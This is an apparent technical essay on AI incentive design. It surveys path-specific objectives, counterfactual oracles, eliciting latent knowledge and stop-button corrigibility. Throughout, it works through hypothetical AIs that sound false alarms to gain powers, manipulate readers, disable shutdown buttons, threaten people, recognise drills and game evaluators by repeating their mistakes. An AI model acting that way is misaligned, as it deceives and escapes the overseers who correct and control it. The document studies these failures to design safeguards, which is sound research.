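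To score the match against the mace, the AI must fill in the last row. Players might buy the weapon they rank highest, choosing the cheaper one if two are tied, in which case the answer is 5 dollars. Or they might buy the weapon they know how to use, in which case the answer is 20 dollars. Both rules fit every match so far. If the AI learns the second rule, it uses the player's knowledge as a proxy for the ranking and keeps choosing the mace, as it would if nobody had changed its score.

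More matches of the same kind won't settle the question. A few unusual players might, but then the AI's treatment of everyone depends on them. For example, if the only person who fights the mace without coming to overrate it is an artist who buys it for its beauty, the AI would conclude that players with an undistorted ranking buy maces.

An experiment might solve this problem, unlike that of the two network searches. The designers could match some players against the mace, then convince them that the two weapons are equally good and see what they buy.

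Even a perfect experiment might not protect the players, because it might show that people do buy the weapon they know how to use. The AI would then be right to predict 20 dollars and would have a genuine incentive to teach players about maces. The players' distorted ranking would be a completely predictable side effect.

The researchers who defined the control incentive accept this limit and added the word "instrumental" to the name to make it clearer. Carey explains that the concept leaves out side effects even if every optimal policy has them. The critics replied that "side effect" makes the problem sound milder than it is. When two variables carry much the same information, the AI can learn to act exactly as it would if it were manipulating the one the designers tried to protect.

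One response is to draw a fuller diagram:

```
choice of opponent → knowledge of the game → purchases
choice of opponent → ranking of weapons    → purchases
knowledge of the game → ranking of weapons
choice of opponent → purchases
```

The designers can now treat knowledge as delicate too and hold both variables fixed, which removes both reasons to choose the mace. The last arrow stands for everything else, such as an opponent who wins and steals all the player's possessions, forcing the player to buy new ones. The designers could give that route its own node and hold it fixed as well. But each variable they hold fixed leaves the AI with fewer ways to increase sales, including fair ones, and if they fixed enough of them, they might as well pick opponents at random.

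### Impact incentives

Carey's concept of an impact incentive does cover side effects of this kind. It compares what happens to a variable $X$ under an optimal policy with what would have happened under some baseline policy $\pi'$. There is an incentive to impact $X$ by more than $c$ if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(X_{\pi}, X_{\pi'})\big] > c$$

where $\delta$ measures the distance between two values of $X$. In the mace example, the player's ranking carries an impact incentive if every optimal policy chooses the mace and the baseline is to choose the longsword.

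The graphical test for an impact incentive is also broader. An impact incentive is possible whenever the decision can affect both $X$ and the score, even by separate paths, whereas a control incentive needs a path from the decision through $X$ to the score. There is no impact incentive if the decision can't affect $X$, because $X$ is then the same under every policy, or if it can't affect the score, because every policy is then optimal, including the baseline. When the decision can affect both, an analyst can build a model where the best decision also changes $X$.

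This test would have warned the designers about the news site and the mace, but it would also flag almost everything else an AI affects. So it is most useful for identifying the few variables the AI can't affect. For the rest, the designers have to work out or measure how large the AI's impact is.

Designers could also penalise the AI for impact. Carey notes that this creates a control incentive where there may have been none, because the AI now gains by keeping the variable close to its baseline. Sometimes designers want that incentive. If political activists use a site to draw people into extremism, a recommender with such a penalty has an incentive to counteract them, whereas one with a path-specific objective doesn't. But the penalised recommender would also have an incentive to resist changes that people make for themselves. Krueger and colleagues often prefer to remove an incentive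 because they don't want an AI to stop people from changing their minds after hearing a good argument.

A penalty can be easier to calculate than a path-specific score. If the penalty compares how often each value of $X$ occurs under the two policies, the designers can run both policies and count. They don't need to know what would have happened to the same person on the same day under the other policy.

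### When influence is the purpose

Many people use a tutor or a therapy chatbot because they want it to change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that trying to rule out influence on people's preferences can leave an AI with nothing useful to do. They illustrate the difficulty with two stories that use the same numbers.

Bob doesn't believe in conspiracy theories and doesn't want to see them. If his AI shows him some, he comes to believe them and wants to see more. If it stops, he goes back to his old views. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. If it does, she becomes energetic and is glad to be nudged, even at times when she will be tired again. If it stops, she goes back to the couch.

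| Judged by the person's preferences | AI does nothing | AI acts |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AI's influence | 10 | −100 |
| Under the AI's influence | −100 | 100 |

An AI that adds up people's satisfaction as they feel it at each step should act in both cases if there are at least three steps. Over three steps, acting earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 points, compared with 30 for doing nothing. Acting seems wrong for Bob and arguably right for Diana.

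Carroll and colleagues class the path-specific method with objectives that judge each step by the preferences people would have had without the AI. Such an objective counts −100 for every step on which the AI acts, so the AI leaves Bob alone but also leaves Diana on the couch. No general rule based on these numbers alone could separate the two cases, because the numbers are identical. (Some people would say that the trainer should respect Diana's wishes while she is tired, in which case the rule gets both right.)

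Stricter rules work less well. Carroll and colleagues consider a rule that forbids the AI from changing how people's preferences develop. In most of their examples, the only policy it allows is to do nothing. Their own proposal lets an AI influence people if every version of a person that the AI could bring about would be at least as well off as without the AI. This permits some influence but still rules out acting on Bob or Diana. They suggest that when no action passes this test, designers should ask whether to build the system.

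The objection is weaker against a path-specific objective than against an outright ban on influence. The objective lets an AI change the delicate variable as a side effect, and the designers decide which variables are delicate. The designers of an AI tutor, for example, needn't treat the pupil's knowledge of algebra as delicate. The difficulty is greatest when good and bad influence work through the same variable. A therapy chatbot, for instance, can either correct a patient's false beliefs or exploit them.

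The officer's declaration in the emergency model is another such variable, because true warnings and false alarms both take effect through it. If the designers forbade the AI to affect the chance of a declaration at all, it would have to report calm every day, and they would lose the 0.28 points a day that honest warnings are worth.

### When an alarm also loosens informal limits

So far in the emergency model, an alarm could help the AI only by leading the officer to declare an emergency. Now suppose an alarm also changes how the staff treat the AI. After an alarm, they stop asking it to explain each search and let it work through the night, whether or not the officer declares an emergency. No rule requires this. The extra freedom is worth 1 point to the AI, both on quiet days and during attacks.

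The earlier path-specific objective, which uses calm as the default report, removes the AI's gain through the declaration but not its gain through the staff.

| The AI's score depends on | Quiet day: alarm | Quiet day: calm | Attack: alarm | Attack: calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual declaration | 12.8 | 10 | 9.3 | 5.5 |
| The declaration after a calm report | 11 | 10 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| The same, plus an accuracy reward $a$ | 11 | 10 + $a$ | 6.5 + $a$ | 5.5 |

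Without an accuracy reward, the AI sounds the alarm every day to get the looser limits. As a result, 81 per cent of days have an emergency but no attack, the same as with the original score. The AI has no control incentive on the declaration and would sound the alarm just as often if the officer ignored it.

There is a large impact incentive, however. Impact here is how often the officer's declaration differs from what it would have been if the AI always reported calm. We assume that whenever the officer would declare an emergency after a report of calm, they would also declare one after an alarm. An AI that always raises the alarm changes the declaration on 90 per cent of quiet days and in 40 per cent of attacks, or 85 per cent of days overall. An honest AI changes it on only 4 per cent of days, always through a useful warning.

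The accuracy reward must now exceed 1 point to keep the AI honest, whereas before any positive amount was enough. The path-specific objective still helps, because the original score would require a reward above 2.8. On the rare quiet day when wide powers are worth 7 extra points, the original score would require more than 7.3, while the path-specific threshold would stay at 1. But the designers again need to know how much the AI gains from an alarm, and they may not even know that the staff relax.

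With a reward above 1, the AI warns truthfully and uses wide powers only after a real declaration. It still prevents attacks when it can, because a patch still scores 10.5 points, while leaving the attack alone scores 6.5 instead of 5.5. But the looser limits make real attacks slightly more attractive, so the AI starts to let them happen once fighting one with wide powers scores more than 17, instead of 19.

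If the designers discover what the staff are doing, they can treat the informal limits as delicate too. The AI then gains nothing from the false alarm, and any positive reward for accuracy is enough again.

The mace problem can also arise here if the AI has to estimate its score from past records. Suppose the officer declared an emergency after every alarm. The quiet days in the records then have either a declaration with loose limits, worth 13 points, or no declaration with tight limits, worth 10. To score a false alarm, the AI needs to know what loose limits are worth without a declaration. The true value is 11, but the records are equally consistent with 13, which would mean that the whole gain came from the staff. An AI that made this mistake would sound false alarms unless the accuracy reward exceeded 3 points. If the officer instead ignored one alarm in ten, the records would include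 quiet days with loose limits and no declaration, which would prevent the mistake.

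## An oracle whose answers are sometimes withheld: counterfactual training

One version of the concert robot earned points at the bar only from guests whose ID a human had checked. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies a similar idea to an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The oracle earns reward only for answers that nobody reads.

An ordinary oracle affects the world through the people who read its answers. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) imagine an oracle that predicts a company's shares will be worthless in a week. If investors trust the prediction, they may abandon the company and bankrupt it, and the oracle then gets a perfect score for accuracy. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a worse case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one of its possible answers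 would persuade people to release it, which would earn it the maximum reward.

### Paying only for unread answers

An episode goes like this:

1. Someone asks for the value of a quantity $F$, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle gives an answer, $o$.
3. A random draw decides whether to withhold the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this event an erasure, $E$, and give it a small probability.
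4. Without an erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
5. After an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. An automated system waits for the true value of $F$ and scores the answer against it.

The reward is therefore

$$R = I_E\, S(F, o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. $S$ is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of $F$. One such rule is $-(F-o)^2$, which gives an expected reward of

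$$\mathbb{E}[R] = -P(E)\Big[\big(o - \mathbb{E}[F \mid E]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(F \mid E)\Big]$$

An answer that nobody sees can't change $F$, so the oracle can affect only the squared term. It does best by answering $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the value it expects $F$ to take if nobody reads the answer. An answer designed to trick its readers gets no reward when people read it and scores badly as a prediction when it is erased.

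*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* describes the same scheme using a coin flip that selects one of two modes. In "read mode" the reward is always 0, which cuts every arrow into the reward, so the oracle has no reason to influence the world. In "reward mode" nobody reads the answer, which cuts the arrow from the answer to the world, so the oracle has no way to influence it.

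Everitt and colleagues combine the modes in a twin network. In simplified form:

```
question                            → answer   (information link)
answer                              → actual world
background facts                    → actual world
background facts                    → world where nobody reads the answer
question                            → reward
answer                              → reward
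world where nobody reads the answer → reward
```

The actual world has no causal path to the reward, so the oracle has no control incentive on it. The world in which the answer goes unread does affect the reward, but the answer can't affect that world.

A path-specific objective also scores an AI by a world that its action didn't influence, but someone has to estimate what that world would be like. In counterfactual training, the designers occasionally withhold the oracle's answer and observe what happens when nobody reads it.

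### When the method works

The draw must be random, and the oracle must not be able to predict or influence it. An oracle that knew people would read its answer would get a reward of 0 whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to answer well. The draw must not depend on the answer either. Suppose the designers withheld half of an AI's alarms but only 5 per cent of its calm reports, and gave one point for each correct answer that was withheld. The AI would then sound the alarm whenever it thought the probability of an attack was above 9 per cent.

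Counterfactual training requires a way to learn the correct answer when the oracle's own answer has been erased unread. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the oracle is asked whether a medical treatment will work, and its answer is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. Questions about what to do are harder, because nobody follows unread advice and so nobody learns how it would have turned out. Other questions take too long to settle, such as Everitt and colleagues' example of how to have a healthy climate in 100 years. An overseer could approve or reject such advice immediately, but then the oracle would again have a reader to influence.

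People must also avoid repeating the question after an erasure. If they put it to a second oracle, the first may predict what happens after they read the second one's answer. The same problem can arise by accident if two organisations run similar oracles with separate random draws, because each oracle then learns mostly from episodes in which people read the other's answer. The organisations could avoid this by sharing one draw.

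Finally, the scoring must be safe from manipulation, whether through the answer itself or by anyone else, and it must still work after the events the oracle is asked to predict. If successful cyberattacks wipe the records, the oracle is never rewarded for predicting one, and its training contains only attacks that failed. A more speculative worry is that another powerful AI, built before the scoring is finished, could take over the scoring and give full marks to oracles whose answers help bring such AIs about. Questions that can be scored soon leave less time for this to happen.

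Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, whose answers people can always read, but it must choose them from a short list of safe ones. This doesn't help in the emergency model, where the AI already has only two possible reports and one of them is enough to get an emergency declared.

### Predictions that change once people read them

In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the prediction. The network learned only from erasures, and its error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on read ones. If a company would have made 6 without a prediction, the oracle predicts 6, and the company makes 7.8 when people read that prediction. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy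 of read predictions would predict 10.5, the only number that would still be accurate after people read it.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the counterfactual answer describes a world where nobody reads it, which is not the world its readers are in. But asking for an answer that stays true once people have read it creates a different problem, because there may be several such answers. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. If the oracle announces 10 per cent, the chance becomes 10 per cent, and announcing 80 or 90 per cent would also make that figure true. The oracle therefore sets the startup's chance of success when it picks which figure to announce.

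Heitzig's remedy is to report a range set by a fixed rule. The rule starts from the chance of success if the oracle gives no information, here 40 per cent. Announcing 40 per cent would lower the chance to 31 per cent, announcing 31 would lower it further, and so on until it settles at 10. The oracle therefore reports "10 to 40 per cent". This assumes that the reaction to a range never falls outside the reactions to the single numbers in it. The answer still influences the founder, but the oracle has no choice about what to report. However, somebody must estimate how people would react to every possible answer, and only the estimate for the answer actually given is ever tested.

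When people want warnings, it is often best to ask the AI what would happen if nobody read its answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance of an attack tomorrow, but only 10 per cent if the staff read a warning and fix the weakness. An AI rewarded for the accuracy of every report would predict no attack, because that would be right 20 per cent of the time and a warning only 10 per cent. An AI rewarded only for the accuracy of unread reports would warn the staff, because an unread warning would be right 80 per cent of the time. After fixing the weakness, the staff would need a second estimate to know how much danger remains.

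### Withholding warnings in the emergency model

Let $T$ be an independent inquiry's finding on whether there was an attack. We assume for now that the inquiry is always right. The designers withhold 5 per cent of the AI's reports at random, and on those days the officer relies on other sources. A withheld report earns 1 point if it matches $T$. All other reports earn nothing.

The AI still gets its usual score for how it uses its powers, but that score must not count towards the choice of report. The designers could use two AIs with separate objectives, or train one AI in a way that keeps the two rewards apart. The expected reward for the report is then:

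| | Alarm | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0.05 |
| Attack | 0.05 | 0 |

Honest reporting is strictly best no matter how valuable wide powers become. If the inquiry were wrong one time in ten, an honest report would yield 0.045 and a false one 0.005.

The two rewards must be kept separate. If the AI chose its report to maximise their sum, a false alarm would still gain 0.95 × 1.8 = 1.71 points through the declaration. To outweigh this, a correct unread report would have to earn more than 34 points, or about 120 on the rare quiet day when wide powers are worth 7 extra points.

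To get this honesty, the designers have to withhold some true warnings from the officer. The loss is the probability of an attack (0.1) times the probability of withholding the report (0.05) times the value of a true warning (0.4 × 7 = 2.8), or 0.014 points a day. The value of honest reports falls from 9.83 to 9.816, still well above the 9.55 the designers get by ignoring the AI. If an attack met with narrow powers scored −60 instead of 2, the loss would be 0.138 points a day. It would also be harder to defend, because the designers would have knowingly suppressed a warning of a disaster.

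In this simple case they don't need to withhold anything. A report about today can't change whether an attack happens today, so with separate rewards they could reward accuracy every day and avoid losing the 0.014 points. Withholding is worth that loss when the report can affect $T$, as with tomorrow's attack, or when a declared emergency would influence what the investigators find.

The AI still waits for a real declaration before it uses wide powers. However, withholding reports barely changes its incentive to prevent attacks. If the AI leaves an attack alone and reports it honestly, the officer declares an emergency with probability 0.88 (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5). The part of the AI that decides whether to patch the weakness therefore lets the attack come if $w$, its score for fighting an attack with wide powers, is above about 10.5, compared with 10.3 when every report is delivered. The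 designers still need to set $w$ correctly or use one of the earlier remedies.

### Rare attacks

So far, attacks have come on one day in ten. If they came only once in every 10,000 reports, the designers would withhold a true warning once in 200,000 reports, which is less than once every 500 years at one report a day. Collecting a hundred such examples would take 20 million reports.

An AI that always reported calm would earn 99.99 per cent of the possible reward. Honest reporting would earn slightly more, but the difference is so small that an AI learning by trial and error might never discover it. Mistakes by the inquiry make this worse. If it wrongly finds an attack on one quiet day in a thousand, about ten of every eleven attacks recorded in the training data never happened. Increasing the reward for a correct alarm gives each example more weight but doesn't add any examples.

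The designers could train the AI on attacks that happened before they switched it on, since its reports can't have influenced those. Everitt and colleagues note that ordinary supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers, works the same way when the answers don't depend on the system's output. The system then keeps acting as if its output didn't influence the answers, even once it does.

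*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a design based on this principle. The predictor learns from a fixed set of records, and its training doesn't reward it for the effects of its answers. People can read its answers, except those that a safety check withholds as too likely to cause harm. The paper proves an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. This limit is low only if such predictors are rare among equally accurate ones and training doesn't happen to favour them, which the paper argues for but can't prove. Another limitation is that the training records contain only past kinds of attack.

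*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* simulates the erasures in the AI's model of the world. The AI works out what would happen if nobody read its answer, but in reality people read every answer. This avoids the harm of withholding answers, but the AI needs a model good enough to predict attacks it has rarely seen.

Simulated attacks are the most direct remedy. The designers stage an attack on a copy of the network, where no officer acts on the report. They know the correct answer because they planned the attack, and they can run many drills without withholding a warning about a real attack.

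The AI may be able to tell a drill from a real attack. Staged attacks might use older software, for example, or never damage anything valuable. An AI that warns of every attack and one that warns only in drills earn exactly the same reward until the designers withhold a report of a real attack, which happens once in 200,000 real reports. The AI has no reason to stay silent in a real attack, but its training has hardly tested whether it will warn of one. If it has also learned to prefer some other outcome, recognising drills would let it act on that preference in real attacks and still earn full reward in drills. Bengio and colleagues cite growing evidence that existing AI models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour.

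Replaying the records of real attacks makes drills harder to recognise. The designers can also compare the reports that people did read with what the inquiry found. But if they retrain or replace the AI because of the results, its reward depends on the reports that people read after all.

### Reporting what only the AI can see

All these versions need someone other than the AI to establish the truth. ARC, a research organisation, asked what to do when nobody can. In its example, an AI predicts what a set of cameras will show, and some actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine whatever is really happening. The AI may need to know about the tampering to predict the picture, but a person watching the picture would not see the tampering. Getting the AI to report such facts is called eliciting latent knowledge.

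Training could produce a "human simulator", which gives the answer a person would reach from the camera images, instead of a "direct translator", which reports what the AI has inferred. If a thief takes a diamond and makes the camera keep showing it in place, the simulator gives the answer that the diamond is still there. The two give the same answers as long as the cameras are accurate.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to formalize this worry in two theorems. In the paper, an answer is honest if it is what the AI considers most likely, and truthful if it is correct. An evaluator scores each answer by comparing it with the evaluator's own best guess. An "evaluation simulator" is an AI that predicts this guess and gives it as its answer.

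One theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI capable enough to find the best policy is dishonest, because it earns more by repeating the mistakes. Suppose one attack in five leaves no trace, so the AI sees it but the inquiry never finds it. Over many attacks for which the AI's answer is withheld, an honest AI matches the inquiry 80 per cent of the time, while one that reports calm about the traceless attacks always matches it. If the officer's other sources miss those attacks too, the AI's false reports of calm lose the designers about 0.12 points a day. Random mistakes are less harmful, because if the inquiry missed one attack in five unpredictably, the AI would still earn the most by reporting every attack.

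The impossibility theorem assumes that the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation. If the training method doesn't favour some equally capable AIs over others, it may produce an evaluation simulator. The proof compares two goals, "say what is true" and "say what the evaluator will believe". Throughout training, every policy that is best for one goal is also best for the other, so we can't tell from the AI's behaviour in training which goal it has learned. The best answers for the two goals differ only when the evaluator makes a mistake.

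This theorem also applies to drills. The designers can stage a traceless attack and reward the AI for reporting it, because they know it is there. But an AI that has learned to report whatever the designers know would pass every such drill and still not report a real attack that nobody else had noticed.

The theorem doesn't contradict Armstrong and O'Rourke's proof. Armstrong and O'Rourke show which answer is best for an oracle that maximises a given reward, while Friedl and colleagues ask what an AI will have learned to maximise. The theorem shows that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee an honest AI. It doesn't show that honesty is impossible, or even unlikely, and it gives no estimate of how often training would go wrong.

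Both theorems assume that the people and the AI describe the world with the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of those variables. Dropping these assumptions would probably make the problem harder. The theorem about predictable mistakes also assumes that the answer affects nothing except the score. This is usually false when people read the answer, but exactly true when the answer is withheld.

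The most questionable assumption is that training doesn't favour one AI over another when both are equally capable. Real training methods do favour some solutions, and designers can try to make them favour honest ones, but this has proved difficult. ARC's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward answers that vary more, since a direct translator's answers reflect differences that a human simulator ignores. A dishonest AI could defeat this by using its hidden knowledge only as a source of random numbers for choosing among the stories that fit the pictures.

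*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a language model under oversight of varying quality, telling it how good the oversight is, and then asking it in use to behave as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. No real evaluator is ideal, so this still relies on the model extending the pattern correctly. Friedl and colleagues suggest basing feedback on what researchers can find inside the AI. Such feedback would fall outside the theorem's scope, but they don't offer a working method.

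Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to predictors of the kind Bengio and colleagues propose, which are intended to favor honesty. The records in that design distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and the predictor must estimate whether X is true to explain why people claimed it. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to settle on the true meaning of X because that meaning explains many records at once, whereas a distorted meaning would need extra complexity to fit them all. They concede that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because the predictor could hold beliefs that it never puts into words.

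## A stop button: paying the AI to be indifferent

Researchers have studied the stop button more than any other trigger variable. When somebody presses it, the AI is supposed to give up its normal goal and shut down. Thornley (2024) defines the shutdown problem as designing an AI that shuts down after a press, doesn't try to prevent or cause one, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, starts from a cruder safeguard, in which a person keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of betrayal. A clever AI would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off, so that it would have no reason to do this. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, wanted more than indifference. A "corrigible" AI in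 their sense also refrains from deceiving its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

### A payment that follows the day's prospects

Suppose an AI runs a warehouse (the example and its numbers are invented). It expects 100 points for the rest of the day's work or 10 for a clean shutdown, and there is an even chance that somebody will press the stop button at noon. If the AI leaves the button alone, it expects 55 points on average. Disabling the button takes effort worth 5 points but leaves it with 95, so it disables the button. If the designers raise the score for a clean shutdown to 150, the AI presses the button itself. If they set the score at exactly 100, it has no reason to do either on an ordinary day. But on a bad day, when the remaining work is worth 60, it presses the button, and on a good day, when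 the work is worth 140, it disables it.

Compensation, or utility indifference, adjusts the payment to the day. A later article, also called *Utility indifference*, writes out the correction. If $U_N$ is the normal score and $U_S$ the score for shutting down, the AI receives $U_N$ when nobody presses the button and $U_S + \theta$ when somebody does, where

$$\theta = \max_a \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid a] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid a]$$

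The correction, $\theta$, is the most the AI could have expected to earn by carrying on, minus the most it can expect to earn by shutting down. On an ordinary day $\theta$ is 90, so a clean shutdown brings 100 points, the same as the AI would have earned by working. On a bad day $\theta$ is 50, and on a good day it is 130. Once somebody has pressed the button, $\theta$ is fixed and the AI can only gain or lose the 10 points for a clean shutdown, so it shuts down.

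The diagram still has a path from the AI's actions through the button to its score, so it admits a control incentive. The model no longer has that incentive because the two scores are equal.

Armstrong and O'Rourke use the same correction on their concert robot when it moves from the door to the bar. A guest with a wristband is worth 1 point at the bar, so the correction subtracts 1 point from the robot's score for each guest who leaves the door with one. The robot gains nothing from extra wristbands, so it goes back to judging age by appearance. At the bar, serving the guest earns the point back and refusing doesn't, so the robot still serves whoever is wearing a wristband, which it didn't do under the policy counterfactual.

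The designers have to calculate $\theta$ correctly. *Utility indifference* reports that its version is now thought to be flawed, and gives the rule "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". In the warehouse, for example, if the AI could make it look as though a shutdown would earn only 4 points, $\theta$ would rise to 96, and a clean shutdown would then earn 106.

An AI may also gain by choosing when somebody presses the button. Suppose half of all days are good and half are bad, and the designers base $\theta$ on the average day without a press. The AI could build a device that presses the button on every bad day. Every day without a press would then be a good day, worth 140 points, so the correction would give the AI 140 points on bad days too. Soares and colleagues called this "managing the news". The designers can prevent it here by basing $\theta$ on what the AI could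 have earned that particular day, which is 60 points on a bad day.

### What an indifferent AI neglects

If a wire in the stop button breaks, an indifferent AI has no reason to spend even 1 point on repairing it, since it expects 100 points with or without a working button. If the wire is useful as scrap, the AI has a reason to pull it out. It also gains nothing by putting stop buttons on any helper robots it builds.

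The AI also has no reason to tell people things that would lead them to press the button. Suppose the warehouse AI notices that its instructions contain a dangerous mistake. Reporting it would take a little time away from its work, and a press would not increase its reward, so it says nothing. It doesn't gain by hiding the mistake either, so people may get a true answer, but only if they know what to ask.

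Compensation also distorts how the AI prepares for the future. Suppose a bet gives the AI 1 point if nobody presses the button and takes away 1,000 if somebody does. The correction cancels the loss, so the AI accepts the bet even if a press is almost certain. More realistically, an AI that expects somebody to stop it at noon will still start a job at 11:59, even if the job is dangerous to leave half-finished.

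Armstrong and O'Rourke prove a general form of this result for unriggable events. If an agent's score is the same constant whenever such an event happens, the agent behaves as if the event were impossible and will bet against it at any odds. Designers can sometimes use this. If the concert robot's whole reward counts only when a human checks the guest's ID, the robot behaves as if humans checked every guest.

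Finally, the AI has no reason to protect the correction itself. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that deleting it wouldn't change the agent's expected reward. They suggest cancelling slightly less than the full value of the new goal to make the correction more stable. In the warehouse, leaving 1 per cent uncancelled would give the AI a tenth of a point for a clean shutdown, and so a tiny reason to cause one.

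### Planning in a world where the button does nothing

Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* removes the incentive without a correction term. The AI learns a model of the real world, and its designers give it an altered copy of that model to plan in. In the copy, pressing the stop button has no effect on what the AI can do next. The AI finds the best action in the copy and performs it in the real world. A separate mechanism stops the AI as soon as somebody presses the real button, a set time passes, or the score the AI expects in the copy is suspiciously high.

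Holtman uses a similar design for a terminal through which people can replace the AI's reward function. An ordinary AI could make 10 paperclips or type in a new function worth $10^{10000}$ points. Even a 1 per cent chance of winning a fight over the terminal would make the fight worthwhile. The redesigned AI plans as though its present reward function will apply for ever, so it makes the paperclips. If people install a new function, it plans with that one from then on. An earlier design of Holtman's behaves identically but uses a "balancing term", a form of compensation. The newer design has the advantage that an engineer can see from the diagram that the AI has no incentive to control the terminal.

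However, the AI lacks only the *direct* incentive to control the button. It may still have an indirect one because of how people behave. Suppose it considers threatening to kill people unless they help it make paperclips. The people in its model behave like real people, so the threat works better if the AI first blocks their access to the button. The causal path now runs from the button through people's behaviour to the paperclips. Trying to block the button gains the AI nothing if it predicts that people would always reach it first, but may be its best plan if it thinks it could stop them in time. The limit on expected score might stop the AI before it acts, but only if the plan looks good enough to exceed the limit.

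The AI also has more ordinary indirect incentives. It might dismantle the terminal for spare parts, so Holtman recommends keeping the terminal far from the factory and leaving cheaper parts nearby. The altered model can create new conflicts. In Holtman's earlier simulations, the people in the AI's model attacked the AI because they had no working terminal, although the real people did.

### When people react to the AI

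A forum post, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, considers training an AI on such imagined cases. In each training episode, the designers decide at random, regardless of what the AI does, whether people want to stop it. The AI earns reward for stopping if they want it to and for working otherwise. It can't change what people want, so it learns to treat their behaviour as evidence of what they want and has no reason to manipulate them.

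According to the post, a commenter called So8res objected that real people do react to the AI. The post's author thinks this matters little for a stop button, because the AI stops at the first sign that somebody wants it to and so encounters very little that differs from its training.

Richer kinds of control are harder. Suppose the AI orders food for a meeting. In training, the designers pick a dish at random, have people ask for it, and reward the AI if they get it. In real use, people object to a dish just after the AI suggests it. After several objections, the AI can work out that people are reacting to its suggestions. But it was trained to care about what people said only as a clue to which dish the designers picked. Reactions to its own suggestions don't provide that clue, so it has no reason to listen to them.

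The author originally replied that the AI would learn an exception and go on treating every request for food as evidence, since nobody in training ever reacts to its suggestions. But training hardly tests this. If an objection follows a suggestion by coincidence one time in ten, five in a row happen once in 100,000 tries, so an AI that stops listening after the fifth objection loses almost nothing in training.

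The author considers several repairs and isn't satisfied with any of them. The designers could reward the AI for its worst case instead of its average, but the worst cases are probably too extreme to be useful. They could make people's reactions in training more realistic, but this would give the AI some control over those reactions. Or they could combine realistic reactions with a training method that ignores the AI's effect on them, but that training might cycle without settling. An officer who questions the AI about its reports all day is more like the guests at the meeting than somebody with a stop button.

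### An AI with no preference about how long it runs

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, starts from the problem that the payment has to be exactly right. If an AI can rank every pair of outcomes, a tie between a short run and a long one breaks as soon as either gets slightly better. Thornley therefore proposes training an AI not to rank short runs against long ones. It has preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths, however good or bad they are. Thornley calls this condition POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories".

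People's preferences have such gaps too. Somebody may pick at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. No set of scores could describe these choices, because pistachio would need the same score as both mint flavours, whose scores must differ. Thornley uses "no preference" to mean that the AI chooses at random. The designers can train this behaviour by lowering the reward when the AI keeps choosing runs of the same length.

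An AI that chose at random between obeying and resisting the button would be useless. Thornley answers that resisting only changes how likely each length is. A competent AI thinks both lengths are possible whatever it does, so it is choosing between gambles over the same set of lengths. Thornley argues that it won't give up anything to shift the odds between outcomes it doesn't rank, just as nobody would bribe an ice cream seller to rig a wheel of flavours they like equally.

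In Thornley's example, an AI cares only about paperclips. If it allows a shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip now and has a 10 per cent chance of carrying on to make 2 more. If it resists, it uses up the resources that would have made the first paperclip but has a 90 per cent chance of carrying on.

| | Total if people stop it early | Total if it carries on | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
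| Resist | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary AI compares the expected totals and resists, while Thornley's AI compares the totals within each column and finds that allowing is better in both. The argument works whenever resisting uses something the AI could have used for its goal, which Thornley thinks is nearly always the case.

The newest version of the proposal adds a rule for cases where one option is better for a short run and the other for a long one. The AI chooses $X$ over $Y$ if

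$$\sum_{l} u_l(X_l) > \sum_{l} u_l(Y_l)$$

where $u_l(X_l)$ is the expected score from $X$ if the run has length $l$. The probabilities of the different lengths don't appear in the formula. Suppose the AI can earn 1 dollar now, or invest and earn 3 dollars later if it is still running. Earning now counts as 1 + 1 and investing as 0 + 3, so it invests. The designers can give more weight to some lengths than to others, which makes the AI behave as if a shutdown had any probability they choose. Thornley regards this as an advantage over Armstrong's and Holtman's agents, which invest for the long term even when people are about to stop them.

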